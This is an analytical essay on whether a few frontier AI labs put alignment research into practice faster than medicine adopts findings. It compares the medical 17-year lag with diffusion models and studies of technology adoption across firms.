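# Do a few frontier AI labs put alignment research to use faster than other fields do?

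## What research-to-use lag is, and why a few labs might shorten it

Research-to-use lag is the time between a research finding and its use in practice. People have worried about it most in medicine, where they usually put it at about 17 years. Much of that delay comes from the number of people who must act. A trial may clearly show that a new treatment works better, but most patients keep getting the old one until thousands of hospitals, each with its own budget, committees and habits, change what their staff do. If the treatment is a new drug, a regulator must also license it before hospitals can use it routinely.

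AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend. A handful of companies make most of these systems, and when one of them changes how it trains its models, everyone who uses the next model gets the change on the day of release. These companies also employ many of the researchers. It is therefore plausible that alignment findings reach practice much faster than medical ones. But this argument has several separate parts, and some could hold even if others fail.

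### Terms

A *frontier lab* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. An *alignment technique* is a method for making an AI system act as its developers intend, or for checking whether it does. This includes tests and monitors as well as training methods.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of such a model into stages. In pre-training, which takes the most computing power, the model learns patterns from large amounts of data. In *post-training*, the developer then refines the model's abilities and behaviour, turning a raw text predictor into a product. The best-known alignment technique, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), is a post-training method. People rate a model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. The stage at which a technique applies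 affects the lag, because a lab can try a new post-training method on a model it already has, whereas a method that changes pre-training may have to wait for the next big training run.

*Adoption* is one organisation's decision to use a technique in a model it trains or deploys. *Coverage* is the share of adopters, or of models and uses, to which the technique applies. A lab that runs a monitor on its public chat product but not on the models its engineers use internally has adopted the monitor with only partial coverage.

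A lag figure means little without its start and end points. For the same technique, the lag from publication to first use in one lab's product may differ by years from the lag from publication to use in every frontier model. Some techniques have no end point yet because no lab has adopted them. In these *censored cases*, we know only that the lag is longer than the technique's current age.

### The stages between a finding and its use

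Seven things have to happen, in roughly this order. The table follows two invented examples, a blood-pressure drug and a detector for false answers.

| Stage | The drug | The detector |
|---|---|---|
| A finding | Chemists see that a compound lowers blood pressure in animals | Researchers see that a small model's internal activity differs when it answers falsely |
| A workable method | A firm makes a dose that patients can take | Someone builds a detector cheap enough to run on every answer |
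| Evidence that it works | Doctors run trials in patients | Researchers test it on large models and try to fool it |
| Knowledge reaching the adopter | Doctors read the results, or a guideline | A lab's engineers read the paper, or wrote it |
| Permission | A regulator licenses the drug | The lab's own managers agree |
| Decision and engineering | One hospital orders the drug and instructs its staff | One lab builds the detector into the system that serves its users |
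| Spread to the remaining adopters | Thousands of other hospitals follow | Perhaps ten other labs follow |

The stages don't always happen in the order a table shows. A lab may start the engineering while the tests are still running, and some of the best evidence arrives only after deployment. Separating the stages is still useful because people often assume that a large amount of time saved at one stage means a large reduction overall. Suppose a technique spends eight years as a finding that nobody can turn into a method, and then two years spreading from lab to lab. Even if it spread instantly, the total would fall only from ten years to eight.

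### Three claims about concentration

The argument that concentration shortens the lag consists of three claims: few organisations decide whether to use a technique, no regulator must approve it first, and the researchers often work for the organisation that would use it.

Having few deciders should mainly speed up the last stage, the spread to the remaining adopters. It may also help adopters learn of new work, since a researcher with a good result can name most of the people who need to hear of it. The number of deciders depends on which companies are included. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that in 2025 published or updated a frontier safety framework, a document describing how a company plans to manage the risks of more capable models. Seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Both numbers are far smaller than the thousands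 of hospitals in medicine. The contrast is weaker for companies that publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model and may undo the lab's alignment work.

Even if only a few labs make the decisions, they may not adopt research together. The Institute's panel gave Anthropic the best overall grade, a C+, and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Those grades are only a rough guide because they cover much besides alignment techniques, including military contracts and whistleblowing rules. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) provides a closer measure by scoring the frameworks of twelve developers. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use at a peer would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%. Much of that gap consists of practices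 that a competitor has described in public. A written policy should be easier to copy than a training method, but the frameworks followed the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, so by December 2025 most companies had had only about a year and a half to learn from one another.

Another argument is that reckless labs will be the ones that lag. The forum post *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* ("p doom" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe) rests on the premise that, without strong advocacy and policy work alongside the research, cautious labs will adopt more outside standards than reckless labs. Reckless labs then pull ahead as cautious ones slow down. The post offers this only as a premise, but it points to a difference from medicine. A hospital that ignores a finding harms its own patients, whereas if the worry is a single very powerful and badly aligned system,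 adoption by nine labs out of ten may not be enough.

The absence of a regulator directly affects the permission stage and indirectly affects the evidence stage, since much of the time spent on medical trials goes into satisfying the regulator that will review them. Bengio and colleagues found, as of February 2026, no established mechanism for validating developers' decisions to accept a risk before they release a model. Governments can still step in. The Future of Life Institute recounts that Anthropic released its model Fable 5 in June 2026 and the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension within days, under an export-control directive that cited national security. The order applied to the whole model, so it could delay a technique only by delaying the model that used it. A lab does not ordinarily need a licence to add a detector or change its post-training.

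An *approval gate*, a test or permission required before use, delays good treatments, but it also forces someone to find out whether a treatment is any good. A lab without one can put a technique into a product within weeks and learn a year later that it never worked, so a short lag to use doesn't guarantee an early benefit.

The claim about employment applies to the most stages. A researcher inside the lab does not have to bring the finding to the lab's attention, can test it on the models that matter, and can talk to the engineers who would build it in. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes AI companies as increasingly doing the work of making models safe themselves, whereas universities once led in AI research. The 2026 LessWrong analysis *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* covers 521 safety papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025. Of the 465 whose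 authors' employers were identifiable, 36.3% had a frontier lab among the organisations behind them. Among the 98 most cited, the share was 52.0%.

"Often" is therefore fair, but "usually" would be too strong. The sample comes from annual reviews of technical safety work, and a count over all machine-learning conferences would very likely give the labs a smaller share. The sample also omits the labs' unpublished work, which would raise their share. The same author judged that only 13 of 477 contributions (2.7%) needed frontier models for their central result. An AI model did most of that scoring, and the author checked only ten cases by hand, so the exact figure is not very reliable. If it is even roughly right, outsiders can produce most kinds of finding, and much of the field's research will start outside the labs and have to reach them before they can use it.

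The claims about employment and about numbers are also in tension. A researcher at one lab is an outsider at all the others, which are its competitors. In-house work may therefore lead the first lab to adopt a result sooner but the last lab to adopt it later.

### Why the length of the lag matters

Suppose that in *T* years AI systems become powerful enough that it matters greatly whether they are aligned, and that the lag is *L* years. A finding helps only if someone makes it within the next *T* − *L* years. If *T* is five, a one-year lag leaves four years in which new research can still help, and a four-year lag leaves one. If the lag is five years or more, no new finding arrives in time, and the only useful work left is to move existing findings through the later stages.

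Nobody knows *T*. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 slows down, keeps its present pace or accelerates dramatically. But the calculation shows why people who expect powerful AI within a few years care so much about *L* and the stages that make it up. Basic theory has to pass through all seven stages, while a more efficient version of a method that already works has perhaps three or four to go. If most of the delay is in the early stages, more researchers might shorten it. If it is in the decision and engineering stages, more papers won't help much, and the effort should go into making techniques easy to use or giving labs a reason to use them.

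### Would a lab use a good idea from outside?

Alignment researchers who argue about strategy on forums give two opposed answers. One commenter guessed that almost all of the difficulty lies in devising an effective method, and very little in getting the leading lab to adopt it. The commenter reasoned that the people who run the labs have enough private doubts about the safety of their work that they would probably adopt a method that worked, especially if its inventors did not mind who got the credit. Adoption could not be made certain, the commenter thought, but a 60% chance was easy to get. This optimism covered only techniques that fit what the labs already build. The same commenter thought it almost impossible to move the labs to a different kind of AI system that would be easier to align, at least until that kind performed about as well as today's.

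Roman Leventov argued the opposite in 2023, in *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers*. SERI MATS is a programme that trains new alignment researchers. He wrote that independent researchers seem to think leading labs will adopt their idea if it is brilliant, and that this won't happen. He thought the obstacle was partly social, but didn't elaborate. He also said the labs already plan to have early, roughly human-level AI systems produce and check alignment research, so they put limited trust in what "mere humans" produce and would rather wait. He added that he might be entirely wrong.

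A commenter replied that if researchers found the ultimate solution and handed it to the labs, the labs would surely use it. That is probably true, but nobody is about to hand over an ultimate solution, and most of the disagreement is about the partial techniques researchers can offer, whose benefits are open to argument. Whether a lab adopts one of these can depend on its leaders' taste, the expertise it happens to have, and how easily the technique fits its existing models. Leventov's second reason also has a weakness, since it applies to human researchers inside the labs as much as to those outside, and the labs still employ many of them.

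Outside advice has changed a lab's work in at least one documented case. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI fine-tuned them adversarially to see how dangerous they might become in the worst case, and asked outside experts to review the method. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* reports that their feedback changed the final fine-tuning process. The company listed the adopted suggestions in a paper and in the *system card*, the report a lab publishes with a model on its tests and safeguards, and gave reasons for declining the rest. OpenAI had invited these reviewers to comment on a project already under way, so their advice was much easier to put to use than an unsolicited paper would be.

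It is more useful to ask under what conditions a lab will use alignment research than whether it will. In October 2021, Redwood Research, a Berkeley organisation that works to make alignment techniques practical, proposed a simple model in an answer in *We're Redwood Research, we do applied alignment research, AMA* (Shlegeris, 2021), in which a lab uses a sufficiently reliable technique if the pressure to do so exceeds the inconvenience. The pressure can come from the lab's leadership or its employees, much as it does when companies spend money on animal welfare or on cutting pollution.

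The answer then listed inconveniences that could stop a lab even where the technique costs nothing in performance or in training:

- The technique may need different algorithms or software. The example was a training system that had to be in Haskell, a programming language less prone to bugs than Python. Haskell is not much harder for the purpose, but all the machine-learning libraries are in Python, and an organisation would be extremely reluctant to do the tedious work of switching.
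- It may make the process more complicated, with more parts that can break.
- It may call for things the organisation is bad at. Machine-learning researchers, the answer suggested, find it annoying to deal with human labellers and so make too little use of methods that need them.
- It may require capable, independent red teams (people who attack a system to find its faults) and managers who take their objections seriously.

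Under this model, a lab might fail to adopt a technique for three reasons. It might not care, which would be surprising, according to the answer, because outsiders could probably persuade every existing lab to do fairly easy things. It might care somewhat but still find the technique too much trouble, and Redwood saw preventing this as much of the point of applied alignment research. Or the technique might make the AI model worse or more expensive, a loss called the *alignment tax*, and then even heavy pressure might fail.

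RLHF depends on human ratings, which are inconvenient to collect, but labs collected them because the method also improved their products. Labs seem willing to accept inconvenience when it gives them something to sell. If a technique only makes a model safer, labs will adopt it only under pressure, and having few adopters doesn't create that pressure by itself.

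## Where the years go when medicine takes up research

The claim that research takes 17 years to reach patients comes from an estimate made in 2000 by Balas and Boren, two health researchers at the University of Missouri. In *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement*, they combined several older studies, each of which had timed one stage, and filled the largest gap with their own calculation. The estimate covers the time from the original research until a procedure reaches a 50% rate of use.

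### How Balas and Boren got to 17

They started with nine procedures, including flu vaccination, mammography, beta blockers after a heart attack and foot care for diabetics. For each, they divided the reported rate of use by the years since the landmark trial. Mammography, for example, had its trial in 1982 and a 70.4% rate of use by 1997, a gain of 4.7 percentage points a year. The nine procedures averaged 3.2 points a year. At that speed, a procedure starting from zero takes 15.6 years to reach 50%.

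They then split the 15.6 years in two. Earlier studies suggested that evidence takes at least 6.3 years to get from publication into reviews and textbooks, which left 9.3 years for it to get from textbooks into practice.

| Stage | Years | Origin of the number |
|---|---|---|
| Original research to publication | about 1.4 | What remains of the 17 |
| Publication to reviews and textbooks | at least 6.3 | Older studies of indexing services and of expert recommendations |
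| Reviews and textbooks to 50% use | 9.3 | 15.6 minus 6.3 |

So the 9.3 years are a remainder that nobody observed directly. The review stage may well have taken longer than 6.3 years, because that figure was a minimum, and any extra time there would shorten the last stage by the same amount. Balas and Boren also report that experts took 13 years after the first successful trials to recommend clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks. Using 13 years for the review stage reduces the last stage to 2.6 years.

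The speeds behind the average also vary widely. Going by the dates of the sources that Balas and Boren cite for current use, clot-dissolving drugs gained 1.1 percentage points a year and cholesterol screening gained 5.9. At those speeds, use of the drugs would take 45 years to reach 50%, and use of the screening would take eight and a half. Averaging the nine times to 50%, instead of the nine speeds, gives about 20 years rather than 15.6. All these numbers assume that use grows linearly.

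Slides on the website of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and medicine, reproduce the chapter's diagram and add that only 14% of original research ever benefits patients. The diagram shows losses of 18%, 46%, 35% and 50% along the way, and multiplying the shares that remain gives 14%. The 17-year figure therefore applies to a minority of research. The rest either had nothing to offer patients or had not reached them yet.

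People who repeat the figure tend to drop these details. The National Academies' *Crossing the Quality Chasm* (2001) changed both the start and end points, giving 15 to 20 years between the discovery of a better treatment and its adoption in routine care. In *Does the "17-year gap" tell the right story about implementation science?*, Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025) looked at 135 articles from 2024 and early 2025 that cite the chapter. Of these, 77 cite it for the 17-year gap and another 28 for the general point that uptake is too slow. Thomson and her co-authors argue that the chapter supports no general figure, since the time depends on the specialty and on what counts as having reached practice.

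### Other start and end points

By 2011, at least 23 papers had quantified some part of the time lag in health research. Few of their figures are comparable, and only Balas and Boren's extended to actual use.

Two other groups also arrived at 17 years, and *Surgical implementation gap*, a study of how surgical trials affect practice in England, describes independent teams converging on a common lag. But the groups timed different things. Grant, Green and Mason (2003) traced five advances in the care of newborn babies back through four generations of papers, each citing the one before. The chain took 13 years for one advance, 21 for another and 17 for the other three. Wratschko (2009) gave 17 years as the upper end of the time between discovering a drug and selling it. The agreement may be a coincidence, or it may reflect how far back citation indexes and people's memories reach, which would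 limit the lag researchers can measure.

Balas and Boren calculated the length of the last stage by subtraction, so a longer review stage shortens the last stage and leaves the total at 17 years. A common correction replaces their 6.3-year minimum for the review stage with the full range of 6 to 13 years and puts the total at 17 to 23. That would be right if somebody had timed the last stage separately.

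More recently, Khan, Neta and Chambers (2022), in *Translating Evidence from Research to Practice for Select Interventions in Cancer Control*, timed the whole path directly for five practices, from publication to 50% uptake. The times ranged from 13 years for doctors' advice to quit smoking to 21 years for mammography, and averaged 15, according to *So what?*, an article on the impact of implementation research. Khan and her colleagues could time only five practices because data on uptake were scarce and the evidence for many practices changed too fast to trace. One of the five reached 50% uptake four years before the first guideline recommended it, so practices evidently don't always need a guideline to spread. Doctors have sometimes taken up treatments for which there was no good evidence at all. *The Evidence-Based Cancer Control Programs website* (Villalobos, Damonte and Chambers, 2026)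 still gives 15 years as the usual time to 50% uptake.

British economists measure the lag from an earlier point, when a funder pays for the research, because they want to know what the money returns. Their estimate of the return depends heavily on the lag. For cardiovascular research, they put the health benefit at about 9% a year with a 17-year lag, 13% with 10 years and 6% with 25. *Estimating the returns to United Kingdom publicly funded musculoskeletal disease research* gives 16 years from funding to health gain. Of these, 9 years are the mean age of 3,237 papers cited in 22 clinical guidelines. The economists added 3 years for the time from funding to publication and 4 for the time from guideline to health gain. *Estimating the returns to UK publicly funded cancer-related research* used the same method and got 15 years, 8 of them from the age of the cited papers. The economists' 4 years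 for the last stage is less than half of Balas and Boren's 9.3. Like theirs, it is an estimate rather than an observed figure, and it comes from the group's earlier work.

The lag can be measured from even earlier, when someone first describes a substance. Science-Based Medicine, a website run by doctors, reports a 2008 study in which Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues took treatments that very highly cited studies had called effective between 1990 and 2004 and looked for the first publication or patent on each. The median gap between that first record and the highly cited study was 24 years, and the middle half of the cases fell between 14 and 44. The median was 17 years for treatments whose benefits later studies did not contradict, and 44 for those that later studies wholly or partly refuted. This 17-year figure measures something different from the three earlier ones. The researchers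 suggest that old remedies such as vitamin E had been available for decades before anyone made implausibly large claims for them. All these lags end at the highly cited study, so they exclude the time the treatment needed to spread.

Newer measurements suggest that the review stage has become much shorter. Borchert, Wullenweber and colleagues (2025), in *High-precision information retrieval for rapid clinical guideline updates*, examined 22 treatments that German cancer guidelines recommended for the first time between 2022 and 2024. Recommendations based on a phase III trial, the large kind that normally decides whether a drug gets a licence, came on average 1.7 years after publication, while those based on smaller, earlier trials came after 3 years. The path from the start of the first human trial to the guideline took about nine years on average and nearly 21 in the slowest case.

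*Tracing the path of 37,050 studies into practice across 18 specialties* supports the same conclusion. It covers the years 2011 to 2020 in UpToDate, an online reference work that more than a million clinicians use. Half of the articles that its editors cited were added within a year of publication, as were three-quarters of the cited phase III trials. However, citation in a reference work is a weaker end point than a recommendation, and these figures leave out everything the editors never cited. In nine of the 18 specialties, they cited fewer than one in ten phase III trials.

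It is not known whether the full lag has also shortened. In *Does It Really Take 17 Years for Clinical Trial Results to Reach Clinical Practice?*, Alper, Dehnbostel and colleagues (2026) say they don't know if any of the older estimates still hold now that the internet exists. They plan to trace 159 reports of trials of an anaemia treatment for kidney patients to their first use in a guideline. Because they chose reports that a guideline is already known to have used, their result will again cover only research that reached a guideline.

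### What causes the delay at each stage

Having many separate adopters best explains the delay in the last stage, from textbook to patient. Even there, the decision often falls to individual doctors rather than the hospital. A doctor has to remember to offer each patient a flu vaccine, and many forget. Balas and Boren cite a pooled analysis of 33 studies, covering 1,547 clinicians, in which simple reminders raised the delivery of preventive care by 13.1%. If that means percentage points, the gain from reminders equaled about four years of progress at the usual 3.2 points a year. Some of the delay also lies with patients, since a woman has to turn up for her mammogram whoever owns the clinic. Separate adopters could therefore account for at most the 9.3 years at this stage, and probably less.

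The review stage is slow for two reasons that are hard to separate. The first is again the number of adopters. Balas and Boren quote an estimate that a general physician would have to examine 19 articles a day, every day of the year, to keep up with the relevant journals. General physicians therefore depend on others to digest the research, which takes years. A specialist team that follows one narrow subject can read the trials itself. The second reason is that a single trial often isn't enough to settle a question, so sensible experts wait for more. The shorter delay that Borchert and colleagues found after phase III trials fits this explanation, although they suggest that large trials may also prompt guideline groups to update sooner.

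The 17 years include no separate stage for approval, because cancer screening and diabetic foot care need no new drug licence and the clock starts only after researchers have done the original research. For drugs that do need approval, DiMasi, Hansen and Grabowski (2003), in *The price of innovation*, found that American drugs took 6 years from the start of clinical testing to the company's licence application and 7.5 years to approval, so the regulator's review took about a year and a half. A 1991 study by DiMasi and colleagues put the two times at 6.3 and 8.2 years, which leaves 1.9 years for the review. Most of the time that people blame on approval is therefore spent collecting evidence. Without a regulator, a company would certainly save the year and a half, but how much of the other six years it saved would depend on how much testing it still chose to do.

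For new drugs, an even longer stretch comes before testing in patients begins. Alper and colleagues cite an estimate that drugs reach the market an average of 28 years after the research that made them possible, with a range of 11 to 67. Subtracting 7.5 years for testing and approval leaves about 20. This is rough because the two figures come from different sets of drugs, but no plausible correction would make the early years a small part of the total. For most of those early years, the finding has not yet led to anything a hospital could adopt.

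*Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* followed 101 very promising claims with clear clinical potential, published between 1979 and 1983 in *Science* and other leading journals of basic research. By October 2002, 27 had led to at least one published randomised trial, five had a licence for clinical use and one was in extensive use. Industry involvement in the original paper was the strongest predictor of testing in people. Clinical testing came about eight times as fast when an author had an industry affiliation, with a confidence interval from 3 to 19. Companies may have chosen to get involved in the findings that were easiest to develop, in which case the affiliation did not cause all of the speed. Still, the result is the closest medical parallel to the claim that AI labs move faster because they employ the researchers, and it concerns the early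 years, long before the number of hospitals matters.

### How much shorter the lag could get

Suppose that some change affects a share *s* of the lag and makes that share *k* times shorter. The fraction of the original lag that remains is

(1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster a program can run when only one part of it speeds up. However large *k* is, the first term stays the same, so the total time can never shrink by more than a factor of 1/(1 − *s*).

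Balas and Boren's last stage takes 9.3 of the 17 years, so *s* is about 0.55. Making that stage ten times faster would leave about 8.6 years, or 51% of the lag. Making it instantaneous would leave 7.7 years, so speeding up this stage alone can shorten the lag at most 2.2-fold. If the review stage also took no time, *s* would rise to 15.6/17 and 1.4 years would remain, making the lag about 12 times shorter.

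Whether the ceiling is 2.2 or 12 depends on why the review stage takes time. If doctors are too numerous and too busy to read trials, concentration should remove the stage and the ceiling is 12. The ceiling is 2.2 if the stage consists of experts waiting for better evidence, because concentration would not be expected to shorten that wait. Other published splits of the lag give different ceilings.

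| Start and end of the lag | Total years | Years removed | Greatest possible reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original research to 50% use (Balas and Boren) | 17 | 9.3, the last stage | 2.2-fold |
| The same | 17 | 15.6, the review and last stages | 12-fold |
| The same, if the review stage took 13 years | 17 | 2.6, the last stage | 1.2-fold |
| Research funding to health gain (British musculoskeletal research) | 16 | 4, guideline to health gain | 1.3-fold |
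| First description of a treatment to 50% use | about 40 | 15.6, everything after the major study | 1.65-fold |

The last row adds the 24-year median from Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues to Balas and Boren's 15.6 years, for a total of about 40. Adding up unrelated studies like this is what makes the 17-year figure shaky, so the 40 is only an illustration, but it shows why the start point matters. Removing everything after the major study saves 15.6 years from either start point, but it leaves almost nothing when counting from the original research and 24 years when counting from the first description of the substance.

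Under the formula, cutting the last stage to a tenth of its length saves 8.4 of the 17 years, but eliminating it entirely saves less than one more year.

### A health service with one owner

A national health service can instruct all its hospitals, so its record should show how much that power shortens the last stage. The most favourable case is dexamethasone, a cheap steroid. On 16 June 2020 the investigators of RECOVERY, a large trial of Covid-19 treatments in the hospitals of Britain's National Health Service (NHS), announced that the drug reduced deaths among patients who needed oxygen or a ventilator. The British government approved it for use in the NHS the same day, before any journal had published the trial. For this drug, the stages that take up the first 7.7 of Balas and Boren's 17 years caused no delay.

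But central control was only one reason this was possible. Doctors had used dexamethasone for decades, pharmacies had it in stock, and the patients were already in hospital, often in the same hospitals that had run the trial. American hospitals have no common owner, yet they had most of these advantages too, and a federal panel of experts recommended the drug before the end of June. Single ownership therefore brought the official decision forward by days. The much larger reduction, from the usual years to days, came from an emergency, a clear result and a treatment that was ready to use. A recommendation also only begins the last stage, because doctors still have to prescribe the drug to each patient.

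In ordinary times the NHS does not respond to trials so predictably. *Surgical implementation gap* compared what English surgeons did before and after particular trials, and included interviews with the people involved. Surgeons did not always change their practice in the direction a trial indicated, and the study gives no single figure to replace the 17 years. When surgeons did not follow a trial, they, official committees and professional societies had weighed it together with other trials and other kinds of evidence, and they often had plausible grounds for not acting on one result alone. Time spent waiting for a second trial is part of gathering evidence, and even a health service with only one hospital would have that delay.

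## How the number of adopters changes the time to full use

Two simple models of how a technique spreads suggest that it would reach all the frontier labs roughly four to six times as fast as a treatment reaches all hospitals, and that for some end points the labs would be no faster. This gain is much smaller than the difference in numbers between perhaps ten frontier labs and thousands of hospitals. Both models start when the technique is ready to use, with five adopters representing the labs and 5,000 representing the hospitals.

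### Adopters who decide independently

Suppose each adopter decides independently, and one that still lacks the technique has a fixed chance of adopting it each month, however long it has waited. Waiting times then follow an exponential distribution, in which most waits are short and a few are very long. Let the average wait be two years for both labs and hospitals, so that they differ only in number.

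With *N* adopters, the first comes after an average of 2/*N* years, because any of the *N* could be the one to move. Then *N* − 1 remain, and the next comes after another 2/(*N* − 1) years. The gaps keep growing until a single adopter is left, which takes two more years on average. Adding up the gaps gives the average time until everyone has adopted:

2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*)

| Which adopter | Average time among 5 | Average time among 5,000 |
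|---|---|---|
| The first to adopt | 5 months | 3.5 hours |
| The middle one | 1.6 years | 1.4 years |
| One particular adopter, such as the market leader | 2 years | 2 years |
| The last to adopt | 4.6 years | 18.2 years |

With a thousandth as many adopters, full use still takes a quarter of the time. Each tenfold cut in the number of adopters saves only about four and a half years.

The slowest hospitals account for most of the 18 years. About 90% of the hospitals have adopted after 4.6 years, when the last of the five labs adopts, but the other 500 take more than 13 further years. The time to the middle adopter hardly changes with the number of adopters. This matters for the comparison with medicine because Balas and Boren's 17 years end at 50% use, and the labs have no advantage at that point in this model.

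Having few adopters also delays the first use. An inventor with an odd idea may need only one organisation willing to try it, and is more likely to find one among thousands than among five. Luck also matters more in a small group. In about one case in eleven, the last of the five labs takes more than eight years to adopt an idea.

### Adopters who copy one another

Organisations often adopt something because they have seen another organisation use it. Hall and Khan (2003) describe an "epidemic" model in which people may all like a new technology equally but hear of it from their neighbours at different times. Uptake speeds up as more people pass the news on, then slows because few people are left who have not heard it, so the share of users over time follows an S-shaped curve.

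The simplest formula for such a graph is the logistic curve. If *x* is the share of organisations that already use the technique, that share grows at a rate of *βx*(1 − *x*) a year. The number *β* measures how contagious the technique is. While almost nobody else has it, each adopter brings in about *β* others a year. If one organisation out of *N* starts, half of them have the technique after

ln(*N* − 1)/*β*

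years, where ln is the natural logarithm. That is 1.4/*β* for five adopters and 8.5/*β* for 5,000. With a *β* of 1, the labs reach the halfway point in 1.4 years and the hospitals in 8.5. The hospitals take longer because a single adopter has to double about 11 times to become 2,500, but only slightly more than once to become half of five.

When organisations copy one another, five labs reach half adoption about six times as fast as 5,000 organisations do. In both groups, going from half to all but one takes as long as reaching half did. A smooth curve is a crude description of five labs, however. If adoptions instead happen one at a time and at random, with the same average rates, the last of five adopts after 4.2/*β* years on average and the last of 5,000 after 18.2/*β*, so the labs reach full adoption a little over four times as fast.

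This advantage could easily shrink or disappear. *β* may be lower among labs, since competitors keep secrets from one another. If it were a sixth of the hospitals' value, the two groups would reach the halfway point at the same time. Copying also doesn't have to start from a single hospital, because a journal or a guideline reaches many at once. If a guideline leads 5% of the hospitals to adopt at the outset, they reach the halfway point in 2.9/*β* years instead of 8.5/*β*.

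### The leading lab, most labs or the last one

Which adopter matters depends on the harm. Some harms grow with use, such as chatbots giving people false answers. For these, each adoption removes its own share of the harm, so the harm that remains depends on average coverage. If adopters act independently and wait two years on average, expected coverage reaches 63% after two years, whether there are five adopters or 5,000.

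If the danger comes mainly from the most capable model, the leading lab's decision is the one that matters. In the model where labs decide independently, that lab waits two years on average, whether it has four competitors or 4,999. Concentration would still help if the leading lab copied others, but that lab may also be the first to try new alignment techniques, and then it would have nobody to copy.

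Concentration helps most if any single badly aligned system could cause a catastrophe, because the danger then remains until the last organisation adopts. The models are least reliable about the last adopter, since they assume that everyone eventually adopts. Suppose instead that each organisation has a 10% chance of never adopting. The chance that all five labs adopt is then 59%, and the chance that all 5,000 hospitals do is practically zero. The labs do better, but in about four cases out of ten they never reach full use, so an average time to reach it is no longer meaningful. One refusal also leaves a far larger gap among the labs. If all organisations are the same size, the gap is 20% of the total, compared with 0.02% among the hospitals.

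Organisations differ in size. If one lab serves 60% of users and four others serve 10% each, the technique reaches half of all users only when the large lab adopts it. The average wait for half coverage rises from 1.6 years to two. The large lab's decision also determines when, or whether, most users get the technique.

The number of organisations can also differ from the number of independent decisions. If the 5,000 hospitals belonged to 50 chains, each of which decided for all its members, the independent model would give nine years to full use instead of 18. It would also give nine years for five labs with ten product teams each, if every team decided for itself. Adopters may also share a cause of delay. If every lab is waiting for the same piece of evidence, they may all adopt within weeks of its arrival.

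### Do firms in concentrated markets adopt sooner?

Both models change only the number of adopters and hold fixed how long an adopter waits or how readily it copies. But having few competitors may itself make a firm adopt faster or slower. Economists have studied this question for decades and reached conflicting answers.

Reinganum (1981), in *On the diffusion of new technology*, analysed an industry in which two firms learn of a cost-cutting innovation. The first firm to adopt it makes substantial profits at its rival's expense, but a firm that waits may pay less, because the cost of buying the technology and adjusting to it can fall over time. Each firm has to weigh the profit lost by waiting against the saving.

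In an invented example, two identical firms can each buy a machine that costs 60 now, and 48, 38, 30, 24 and 20 in the next five years. It earns its owner 9 a year while the rival has none, and 5 a year once both have one. One firm buys in year two, since waiting until year three would save 8 and lose 9. The other can earn only 5 a year, so it waits until year four, when another year's delay would save just 4. They adopt two years apart despite being identical. Reinganum's *Market structure and the diffusion of new technology* (1981) extends the result to larger industries, showing that identical firms with perfect information still adopt in sequence, even if there are infinitely many of them, as long as adopting is worth less the more firms have already done it. Some delay between adopters would therefore remain even if every lab knew everything about a technique from the first day.

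In these models each firm chooses its adoption date in advance. Firms that can watch and react to one another may behave differently. In the example, the early buyer is 4 better off than the late one, so the late one would rather be first by buying in year one, and its rival could respond by buying even sooner. The advantage of being first disappears only at the starting price of 60, so this race can bring the first purchase forward by up to two years, while the second stays in year four. If being first brings very little gain, however, the firms may not race, and both may wait and adopt together at a late date.

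Rivalry may not be needed to explain why adopters move at different times. Quirmbach (1986), in *The Diffusion of New Technology and the Market for an Innovation*, derived the same staggered pattern without it, by assuming that later adoptions bring smaller benefits and cost less. He also found that a joint venture adopts more slowly than firms do under other market arrangements. A plausible reason is that partners gain nothing as a group when one takes customers from another. If so, having fewer independent decision-makers could slow adoption, which is the opposite of what the counting models predict.

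Tougher competition does not reliably speed up adoption. Milliou and Petrakis (2009), in *Timing of Technology Adoption and Product Market Competition*, compared firms that compete on price with firms that compete by choosing how much to produce. Price competition is usually tougher, yet the firms that chose quantities could adopt earlier.

Studies of real markets have not settled the matter. Hannan and McDowell (1984), in *The Determinants of Technology Adoption*, studied when banks installed cash machines. Because banks compete locally, Hannan and McDowell could compare how one technology spread through many markets with different numbers of competitors. They estimated the chance, at each point in time, that a bank without a machine would adopt one. That chance was higher for larger banks and, all else equal, for banks in more concentrated markets, where a few firms do most of the business.

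*A Dynamic Analysis of the Adoption of a New Technology* (Levin, Levin and Meisel, 1987) used a similar method to study the optical scanners that read barcodes in food stores, and found the opposite, that firms in less concentrated markets tended to adopt sooner in the early years. So did firms with large stores and firms in places with higher incomes and wages. The effects of concentration and size weakened later, as other firms followed the early adopters.

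Cash machines and scanners benefited their owners in different ways, which may explain the opposite signs. Hannan and McDowell (1990), in *The Impact of Technology Adoption on Market Structure*, found that banks had some success using cash machines to win business from competitors. The machines are also worth more to a bank that can put them in many places, and *Adoption of Technologies With Network Effects* found that banks with more branches adopted sooner. Scanners saved labour, but Basker (2012), in *Raising the Barcode Scanner*, estimated that they raised a store's labour productivity by only about 4.5% on average in the first few years, a small gain relative to the fixed costs. A firm with few competitors could easily put off such an investment, while a firm under pressure to cut costs might not. This explanation is a guess, since neither study tested it against the other's technology.

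Cause and effect are also hard to separate. The 1990 study found that concentration rose after large banks installed machines and tended to fall after small banks did. Market structure therefore depends partly on who adopted, and an economist who measured it late in the process could mistake an effect of early adoption for its cause.

The bank data do support the idea that firms copy their rivals. Hannan and McDowell (1987) found that a bank became more likely to install a cash machine once its rivals had. So competitors in the same town can have a *β* well above zero.

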